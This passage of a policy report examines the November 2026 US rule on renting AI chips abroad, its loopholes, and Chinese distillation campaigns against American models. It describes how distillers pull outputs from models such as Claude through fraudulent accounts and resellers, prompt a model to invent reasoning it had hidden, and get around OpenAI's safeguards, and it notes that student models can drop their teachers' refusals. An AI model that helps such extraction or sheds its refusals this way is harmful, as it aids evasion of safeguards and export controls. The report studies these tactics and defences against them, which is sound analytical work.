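Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, has called cloud rental the "weakest link" in US export controls. Gottheimer objects to letting China "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy", and the House Select Committee on the CCP has also warned about the practice. They mainly argue for consistency. The United States controls these chips because of what people can do with them, and someone who rents them can do most of the same things. Exceptions include autonomous weapons, which need a chip on board. BIS eventually took much the same view, describing its November 2026 control as a "logical extension of existing controls".

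Nvidia argues that wide access to American computing power keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Supporters of controls reply that Chinese companies are using that access to catch up and compete with American AI developers. US cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Tan expects Chinese customers on five- to seven-year contracts to use much of the region's new capacity. If the US restricted this access, both the cloud companies and the host countries would lose business, and the host countries would probably resent US rules about data centres on their territory.

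Another argument for leaving rental open is that it lets the United States see what Chinese developers are doing, because US law allows intelligence agencies to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This argument is reasonable when Chinese companies rent from American providers, but weak when they rent from a small foreign operator, which may keep few records and have no reason to share them with Washington.

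Rental also gives the United States leverage, because a provider can cut off a tenant, while a sold chip is hard to take back. Tan warns that the United States can use this leverage only once, since China would respond by developing its own chips faster and might restrict rare earths again. Supporters of controls think blocking cloud rental would increase US leverage, because China would have a greater need for licences to buy chips.

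The effect of cutting off a company's access to rented chips depends on how it uses them. If it runs a chatbot on them, the service slows or stops. If it has used them to train a model, it can keep the weights and run the model elsewhere. Most of the reported cases involve training, so cutting off access is less effective the later it happens.

The practical objections to restricting cloud access are stronger. BIS already struggles to police hardware, and cloud providers would have to do most of the customer checks. Tom's Hardware warned in December 2025 that aggressive controls also encourage grey markets. Some foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, although Chinese makers currently have few to export. Tan concludes that the United States will eventually need some restriction on cloud access if it keeps trying to hold back China's AI. Tan would start with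 strict checks on Entity List companies and their affiliates, and limit licence reviews to clusters large enough to train frontier models.

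## What does the November 2026 rule on remote access control, and what does it leave out?

Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has restricted the rental of advanced AI chips abroad by controlling shipments of the hardware. Exporters need a licence to ship these chips to a data centre if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. They also need a licence for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever rents the chips. The rule also tightened the checks on foundries and repealed the control on model weights.

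BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but BIS may still revise it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

### The data-centre control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the control in § 744.24 of the EAR. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will give a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or one with an ultimate parent there, "direct or indirect access" to a "significant volume" of computing power. The control also applies to reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS reviews applications case by case. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers AI chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, the related .z items, and associated software and technology, but not HBM shipped on its own.

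BIS still needs a shipment or transfer of hardware before it can require a licence. The rule therefore doesn't treat remote access itself as an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes it that way. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows BIS's 2009 position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

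A company counts as knowing something if it is aware that it is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided finding out. The test is what the company knew at the time of the transaction. A server maker that ships to a data centre with no Chinese customers, and no sign of any to come, doesn't need a licence under § 744.24. But BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, so a seller who never asks about a data centre's customers is taking a risk.

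The rule also covers changes of use after the export. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers, and a year later a Shanghai start-up wants to rent 2,000 of them. The original seller hasn't broken the rule, but the operator now needs a licence before it can serve the start-up. BIS can require this because a change in an item's end use counts as an in-country transfer, even if the item stays in the same rack. The requirement also binds a later owner who had no part in the original export.

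The usual 25 percent *de minimis* allowance for foreign-made goods with controlled US parts doesn't apply if the reexporter knows that the product will supply computing power covered by § 744.24.

Data centres that were already supplying this much computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS is using the unusual penalty of threatening a data centre's future supplies, perhaps because it would be harder to argue that continuing an old rental involves a new transfer. The threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips, but weaker for one that plans to run its existing servers until they wear out. Qualifying shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December 2026 to arrive.

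The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos each user sees. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". The exception is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems and also develop leading AI models.

### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

BIS set the threshold for a "significant" volume at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of the chips that the customers can use. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

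12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia sells many of them in racks of 72, and its published specifications give these approximate figures.

| Hardware | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | 72-chip racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 758 | – |
| B200 in an eight-chip server | 36,000 | 333 | – |
| GB200 rack | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 |
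| GB300 rack | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 |

A customer could therefore rent four GB200 racks without passing the threshold, but only two GB300 racks. Under the EAR's calculation, the GB300 has a higher TPP than the GB200 because it is faster in 4-bit mode, even though the two are about equally fast in 8-bit mode. For 8-bit training, 200 GB300 chips provide about a third less computing power than 758 H100s, even though both add up to 12,000,000 TPP.

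The reported deals from the previous section all far exceed the limit. INF Tech's 32 racks in Indonesia come to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan come to 540 million TPP, or 45 times the limit.

DeepSeek's V3 gives an idea of what a company could do just below the threshold. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that training the model took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same computing power as H100s. With 758 chips, the same work would take:

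2,790,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,680 hours, or about 153 days

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about 57 days. If a smaller cluster were just as efficient, a company could use one to train a similar model in about five months without its provider needing a licence under § 744.24. This estimate leaves out the experiments that DeepSeek ran before the final training run.

The comparison is dated, because V3 is now well behind the leading models, which take far more computing power to train. Training methods have also improved, so the same 2.79 million chip-hours would now produce a better model. Tan thought that even INF Tech's cluster was far too small to train a new frontier model, and the threshold is about an eighth of that cluster's size. The threshold still allows plenty of research, fine-tuning and training of smaller models.

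The threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at any one time, not how long the customer uses it. Over a year, 758 H100s provide 6.6 million chip-hours, enough to train V3 more than twice. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for one week uses 336,000 chip-hours but is well over the threshold.

It is also unclear whether BIS would count customers separately or together, because its explanation of the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and elsewhere to computing power for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each is below the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million TPP. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for industry comments.

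### The five-country requirement

BIS says it chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to these countries even if no Chinese company is involved. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restored the older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Vietnam and several Gulf states.

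The requirement for the five countries doesn't apply to chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local operators, who have to wait for a licence to buy the same chips. But the exclusion doesn't cover § 744.24, so an American company in Malaysia still needs to consider who its tenants are.

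The table shows how the two requirements apply to new shipments of H100s. None of the data-centre owners has a Chinese parent, and the Chinese tenants aren't running recommender systems.

| Data centre | Tenant | Five-country licence? | § 744.24 licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian | Yes | No |
| US company in Malaysia | Malaysian | No, with reporting | No |
| US company in Malaysia | Chinese, 2,000 chips | No, with reporting | Yes |
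| Japanese company in Japan | Chinese, 2,000 chips | No | Yes |
| Japanese company in Japan | Chinese, 500 chips | No | No |
| US company in Virginia | Chinese, 2,000 chips | No | No |

A company headquartered in California with a Chinese ultimate parent seems to fit the wording of the exclusion, since BIS's summary lists a US headquarters *or* a US parent as the requirement. But it would gain little, because the headquarters test still requires a licence when such a company receives the chips abroad.

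The five-country requirement partly makes up for the weakness of the knowledge test. A seller may not know who will rent the servers, but it knows it is shipping them to Malaysia, and BIS can ask about tenants before granting the licence. BIS has no such opportunity in Japan, where it still relies on the seller and operator to recognise that they need a licence.

BIS also warned foreign governments that it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List.

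### Can a company still get around it?

BIS wants to stop Chinese-headquartered companies from using American technology in foreign data centres to train or run advanced AI models. The rule works well when one tenant rents a large cluster from one operator, but other arrangements are harder to control.

A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten data centres. Each site would have 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold, but the total would be more than nine times the threshold. BIS anticipated this and counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network connections let them pool resources, share work and copy data, so that they operate as one.

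This should work fairly well against large training runs, because the sites would have to exchange results constantly, which would make them look much like a single data centre. It works less well against running a finished model, since each site can hold its own copy and answer different users. Ten unconnected sites could also run separate experiments or generate training data. If different companies own the sites, each may not know about the others, and only the tenant would know the total.

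**Mixed use.** The chips that train a recommender system can also train a chatbot. Suppose a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s and tells the operator that it uses 1,400 for recommendations and 600 for language models. If the operator can leave out the recommender share, the remaining 600 chips come to 9.5 million TPP and stay below the threshold. If it has to count every chip, the total is 31.7 million. The operator would struggle to check the split, because many cloud providers can't see what their customers are running, and the customer could change it quickly. Some recommender systems now use nearly the same model designs as chatbots, so even a close look at the software might not show which one is running.

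The rule still applies if a Singapore reseller rents the chips and passes the access on to a company in Shenzhen, because the words "direct or indirect" cover that arrangement. It also applies to computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered company, which appears to include power supplied to a contractor that trains a model for a Chinese client. Both arrangements are hard to detect because the data centre's operator sees only the reseller or contractor.

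Section 744.24 doesn't cover a non-Chinese developer that trains a model for itself and later sells it to a Chinese company, because the computing wasn't for the buyer, at least if the two hadn't arranged the sale beforehand. It also doesn't cover a Chinese start-up that genuinely moves its headquarters to Singapore and has no parent in China, though the five-country requirement would apply to chips sent to Singapore for the start-up.

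**Chips from other countries.** Section 744.24 covers only items subject to the EAR. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to nearly all advanced AI chips, so a buyer can't avoid the control just by choosing a non-American brand. Chinese chips are the main practical alternative. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend processors had probably been made in breach of US rules and that using them could violate General Prohibition Ten. A Malaysian data centre that used Ascends might still break US law, but BIS would have much less leverage over an operator that didn't also want Nvidia chips.

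Section 744.24 also doesn't cover H20s, however many a data centre has, because these weaker chips are outside 3A090. H20s are poor at training large models but good at running them, and BIS gives both uses as reasons for the rule.

The control doesn't reach an ordinary data centre in the United States, because selling and installing chips inside the country involves no export, reexport or in-country transfer. BIS's explanation describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located", but its summary refers to "overseas" ones. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

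BIS limited its stated aim to foreign data centres, so it can say that the rule meets that aim. But a model trained in Virginia is just as useful to a Chinese developer as one trained in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would address this gap directly, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* confirms that the bill is meant to cover some computing power hosted in the United States.

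### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the headquarters test. It says that test already requires a licence to export advanced chips "for" Chinese-headquartered companies, which is broader than "to" them. If "for" covers chips that an operator bought mainly to serve a Chinese tenant, some of the earlier deals may have needed a licence. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about those deals both significant and contestable, and lists enforcement risk among the things companies should now reassess.

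The industry has a good argument that these rentals were legal before the November rule. BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power was not an export, and it describes the November restrictions as "new". If the headquarters test had already covered these rentals, BIS would have had little reason to adopt § 744.24 or to give existing services 90 days to apply for a licence. Some deals could still have been illegal for other reasons, such as a hidden Chinese parent company or chips that later went to China.

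Michael Parekh (2026) made a similar policy argument in *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*. Responding to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of Nvidia's business in Malaysia, he wrote that most of what it described was "a system the US government chose". He is right about the ordinary rentals, but a government can still end a practice it has tolerated for years.

### Who wrote the rule?

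The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. An agency rarely credits other parts of the government with writing its rule, which suggests that BIS's leaders wanted to make clear whose policy it was. The credit doesn't affect the rule's legal force, since BIS issued it under its usual powers. BIS will still have to interpret the rule and decide licence applications.

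Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had recently left his post as Nvidia's chief executive and had returned to it by early December. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. One of those critics, John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a sign that "America is serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes".

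### How companies and China responded

Nvidia had already begun to limit the rental business. A week before the rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia wanted at least 51 percent of its cloud partners' business to be non-Chinese. For large operators, that quota was much looser than the rule. Under the quota, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could have rented nearly 5,000 to Chinese companies, more than six times the rule's threshold.

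Sellers have since gone further than the law requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia chips now refuse to supply neoclouds (firms that rent out AI computing power) if any of the capacity will go to Chinese companies. The rule would allow small rentals, recommender systems and anything that BIS licenses, but a seller has little to gain from checking a tenant's exact TPP and could face a penalty for getting it wrong.

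Thousands of Nvidia B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. According to Stan, Asian operators are looking for American customers instead, and rental prices for the B300 fell about 7 percent in a month. The drop is fairly small, and some of it may have come before the rule.

Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Super Micro can't deliver servers their customers there have already ordered, and that banks have paused related loans. SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Delayed projects may still go ahead with a licence or different tenants, so the figure doesn't measure how much computing power Chinese companies have lost.

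SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them overseas. This would exploit a weakness in the rule, since a company can split the running of a model among small, unconnected sites much more easily than it can split a training run. It would also increase demand for training chips in China, where Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed products and domestic manufacturers are short of memory.

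Stan reports that China has threatened countermeasures. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told CNBC that the rule was meant to "close off indirect access". He mentioned remote use and smuggling through Southeast Asia.

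## How does distillation carry a model's abilities abroad, and does the law reach it?

The November 2026 rule controls chips, so it doesn't stop a developer in Shanghai from sending questions to an American model and keeping the answers. The chips and the model's weights stay in the American company's data centre. But if the developer trains its own model on enough of those answers, a process called distillation, the new model gains some of the American model's abilities. American AI companies' terms of service forbid distillation when the aim is to build a competitor, but no published US export rule clearly covers it.

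### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they are training the student. The basic method has three steps:

1. The developer collects questions, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally with its reasoning written out. The developer can then discard bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
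3. The developer trains the student on the answers, adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

A teacher model can also grade the student's own answers, as Seetharaman and Arámburo describe for Reuters. The grades are used for reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade answers as well as to supply them.

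Nobody disputes that distillation itself is legitimate, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A Chinese company short of chips has another reason to do it, because it can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it in training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

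### Training on probabilities and training on text

A language model doesn't choose its next token directly. It first gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and then picks one. Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is". It might give "Canberra" 90 percent, "Sydney" 7 percent and everything else 3 percent. A developer who owns the teacher can train the student to match all of these numbers by minimising:

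Loss = − sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

An outside customer usually sees only the word "Canberra". The loss for that token is then simpler:

Loss = − log of student's probability for the token the teacher chose

The probabilities contain more information. For example, the teacher assigns a much higher probability to Sydney than to Tuesday, though both are wrong. A customer could recover some of this information by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Some commercial services have returned probabilities, but only for a few of the most likely tokens.

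*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) showed how useful the probabilities can be. A small network trained to recognise handwritten digits made 146 errors on a test of 10,000. When it was trained to match a larger network's probabilities, it made 74, almost as few as the larger network's 67. The reported Chinese campaigns against American models had to work mainly with text rather than probabilities, and for a long time it wasn't clear how much ability text alone could transfer.

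### How much ability transfers

Early imitations of OpenAI's models looked more capable than they were. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples that they had bought from OpenAI's service for less than $500, and it seemed to behave much like OpenAI's own model. Gudibande and colleagues (2023) then tested such imitations more carefully in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, training models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the imitations had mostly learned its confident, well-organised style.

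The difference was clear on a factual quiz called Natural Questions. The 13-billion-weight model scored 20 percent before it learned from ChatGPT and 15 percent after training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers instead trained it on examples ChatGPT had generated to resemble the quiz, it scored 27 percent, close to ChatGPT's 31 percent. Even in 2023, distillation could transfer a narrow skill if the developer asked for examples of it.

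Reasoning models changed what distillation can transfer, because they write out long solutions before answering. A student model can learn from these solutions how to break a problem down, check a step and go back after a mistake. In its January 2025 paper on R1, its first major reasoning model, DeepSeek compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. It trained one copy by large-scale reinforcement learning and another on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions.

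*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer examples, 1,000 hard questions with the reasoning that one of Google's Gemini models produced for them. Training a version of the same Alibaba model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours.

| Training of the 32-billion-weight model | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, without a teacher | 47% |
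| 800,000 examples from R1 | 73% |
| Alibaba's own training only | 27% |
| 1,000 examples from Gemini | 50% |

The AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, has only 30 problems a year across its two papers, so each is worth about three percentage points. The second pair of results is therefore less precise than the first, but a rise from 27 to 50 percent still means about seven more problems solved. When the researchers made the student model generate longer reasoning, it scored 57 percent, against 60 percent for its Gemini teacher.

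Alibaba had already trained the student model, Qwen2.5, on about 18 trillion tokens, so the thousand examples mostly taught it to use mathematical ability it already had. The choice of questions also mattered, since 1,000 picked at random produced a much smaller gain.

These experiments mostly tested maths and short programming problems. By 2026 the more valuable skill was working as an agent, which means carrying out long tasks with software tools. Anthropic says its Chinese competitors were mainly after this skill. There is much less public evidence on how well agent skills transfer from one company's model to another's. According to one analysis, the gain from any one campaign is difficult to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill and the student model (Just Security).

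### Hidden reasoning and other defences

If written reasoning is the best training material, the obvious defence is to hide it. OpenAI began doing this with o1 in September 2024, showing customers a summary instead. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek responded to this kind of obstacle by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step.

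An explanation produced afterwards may not match what the model did, but it could still be useful for training another model. Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a model on 17,000 long worked solutions. Using solutions with wrong answers lowered its accuracy by only 3.2 percent, while shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. A student model seems to need coherent reasoning more than correct reasoning, so a plausible explanation produced afterwards might work nearly as well as the original reasoning.

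Another defence is to make a model's answers less useful for training without making them much worse to read. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that, when the teacher has several reasonable tokens to choose from, favours those that would most impair a student model's learning. Students trained on the altered text learned considerably less, but the teacher also lost some accuracy. The tests used small open models, and it is hard to know how well the method would work against a developer that filters its data or collects it from several teachers.

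US security agencies have since advised AI companies to do something similar, by subtly altering their output for suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* argues that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that wouldn't affect legitimate customers.

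Companies could also catch more distillers by sharing information about fraudulent accounts. They share less than they could because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors exchange, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

### What distillation can't replace

Most of the computing power used to train DeepSeek's V3 went into pretraining, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours in total, of which only about 5,000 went into the later stages, where a developer would normally use a teacher model's answers.

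The amounts of data differ just as much. Anthropic counted about 16.5 million exchanges in the first three campaigns that it disclosed. If each produced 2,000 tokens of useful text:

16.5 million × 2,000 = 33 billion tokens

V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 450 times as many. Queries could not plausibly supply that much text, so a Chinese developer still has to do its own pretraining and needs chips for it. It may have bought those chips or rented them abroad.

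Large-scale reinforcement learning is harder to separate from distillation. DeepSeek's experiment suggests that copying a good teacher can be a cheaper way to improve a modest model than training it by trial and error, but someone has to train the teacher first. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing limits might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If a developer adds reinforcement learning after distillation, the student can overtake its teacher, and distillation will still have saved the developer time.

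In an April 2026 memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, acknowledged that distillation does not let foreign companies replicate the full capabilities of American AI, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers also warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

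### What AI companies and the US government have disclosed

Anthropic published the most detailed account in February 2026. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
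| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

Anthropic said it had traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It said it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The accusation is quite specific, but Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying logs. It also competes with the accused companies and has long supported export controls.

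The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much each company gained. DeepSeek's total is the smallest, less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples in its own R1 experiment, but the Gemini experiment needed only 1,000 examples. An exchange may also be one small step in a long agent task, or a test that nobody used for training.

In a June 2026 letter to the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). That is considerably more than the other three campaigns combined.

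OpenAI has made its case against DeepSeek mainly to Congress. In 2025 it told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and that R1's phrasing and reasoning resembled those of its own models. Similar phrasing is weak evidence on its own, because ChatGPT's answers are widely posted online and end up in other developers' training data. In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI said it had directly observed accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through intermediaries that hid their origin. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to Bloomberg's account of the memo in the Taipei Times (2026).

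Google reported attacks on Gemini too, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its reasoning. It said such attacks also came from outside China.

Much of the Chinese traffic goes through resellers. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with other customers' requests. The House committee identified a reseller called CloseAI that advertises "model distillation training" and counts Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu among its customers. But many people in China use resellers just to access Claude or ChatGPT, which they can't buy directly, so the size of the reseller market is a poor measure of the amount of distillation.

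The White House adopted the companies' account in April 2026. In a memorandum, Kratsios said the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, and promised to share it with American developers. He deferred penalties. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware of it, but didn't say that Beijing had ordered it.

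The agencies also objected to DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3, which they said leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The objection seems fair if DeepSeek did obtain such data, though DeepSeek said at the time that the figure covered only the final training run.

### How much of China's progress does it explain?

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's questions about the advisory. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge when *Nature* published the company's R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, couldn't rule out copying but thought that other laboratories' replications made that explanation unnecessary.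 The agencies say in the advisory that R1 did copy reasoning from OpenAI's models, but they haven't released evidence that would settle the question.

Chinese officials have mostly rejected the accusations. A spokesman for the embassy in Washington called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and Beijing dismissed its claims shortly before planned talks with the US (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)). The embassy had earlier said China "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. A centre at Fudan University sees the campaign as extending older American complaints about stolen technology, and expects it to lead to sanctions and controls on models and algorithms.

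The two governments were closer in private than in public. AsiaOne reports that at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments.

Informed people disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling the question would require knowing how good the Chinese models would have been without training on American models' answers, which only the Chinese developers could test.

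In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of using distillation to copy Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June, was unavailable from 12 June until 1 July, and Moonshot was presenting K3 in Shanghai by 20 July. Moonshot would therefore have had about three weeks of ordinary access. That is long enough to add a late round of training, as MiniMax's quick switch suggests, but too short to explain K3's pretraining. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more.

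Anthropic argues that much of China's rapid progress came from distilling American models, so people are wrong to take it as proof that chip controls have failed. It also says that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. The first argument is reasonable, though limited. The second is weaker, because seven chip-hours were enough to transfer a useful amount of reasoning in the Gemini experiment, and no realistic chip control could prevent that. Chip controls limit pretraining and large experiments far more than they limit distillation.

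Distillation also raises a safety concern, because a student model may learn the teacher's abilities without learning to refuse the same requests. The Jamestown Foundation reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found Chinese models that draw on Western ones in military and public-security applications.

### Are a model's answers controlled technology?

The EAR defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, among other activities. Some of a model's answers could meet that definition. If a model gave a user in China detailed, non-public instructions for making a controlled chip, the exchange could be an export of controlled technology, just as an engineer's email containing the same instructions could be.

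Most answers in a distillation campaign are things like solutions to maths problems, working code for ordinary programs, and explanations of how to approach a task. The EAR controls technology mainly by the item it relates to, and AI models are no longer on the Commerce Control List. So even if such text counted as "technology" for developing an AI model because the buyer will use it that way, it would be at most EAR99, which usually needs no licence for China.

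Whether the law applies could still depend on the recipient. BIS put Zhipu, now called Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025, so a supplier needs a licence to send it even EAR99 technology. An American company that knowingly sold a model's answers to Z.AI might be breaking the rules if answers count as technology, but probably isn't if they are just the product of a service, as BIS has long said about computing time. BIS hasn't published a view on this.

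An export licence requirement applies mainly to the exporter. A developer that uses false identities has deceived the American company that would have needed the licence. Under this report's definitions, distillation is usually avoidance of export controls, even when it breaks a contract or involves fraud.

### The control on model weights

BIS once controlled AI models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies from close allies. Published weights were exempt, however powerful the model.

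BIS never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule removed the ECCN, as Morrison Foerster note.

Even if BIS had enforced 4E091, the control wouldn't have stopped distillation. It was aimed at someone moving a model's weights abroad, for example by copying them to a foreign server. A distiller uses text the original model produces to train a different model, and never gets the original's weights.

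The student's weights could in theory have come under the control, since it extended to some models that foreign companies trained on controlled American chips. But the same threshold applied. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights in use multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

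That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. A much larger Chinese model might have crossed it, but only because of the computing power used to train it, whether or not it had learned from Claude.

### Contracts, hacking laws and trade secrets

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' output to train competing models. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the Chinese campaigns as a breach of their terms of service, "i.e. a contractual violation". The usual remedy is to close the account. An American company could sue, but it would have to identify the real customer and then collect damages from one in China.

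Other US laws might apply, depending on how the developer got access:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't violate one of its main provisions merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. That helps a customer with a genuine account, and is much less help to one who used stolen credentials or kept coming back under new names after a ban.
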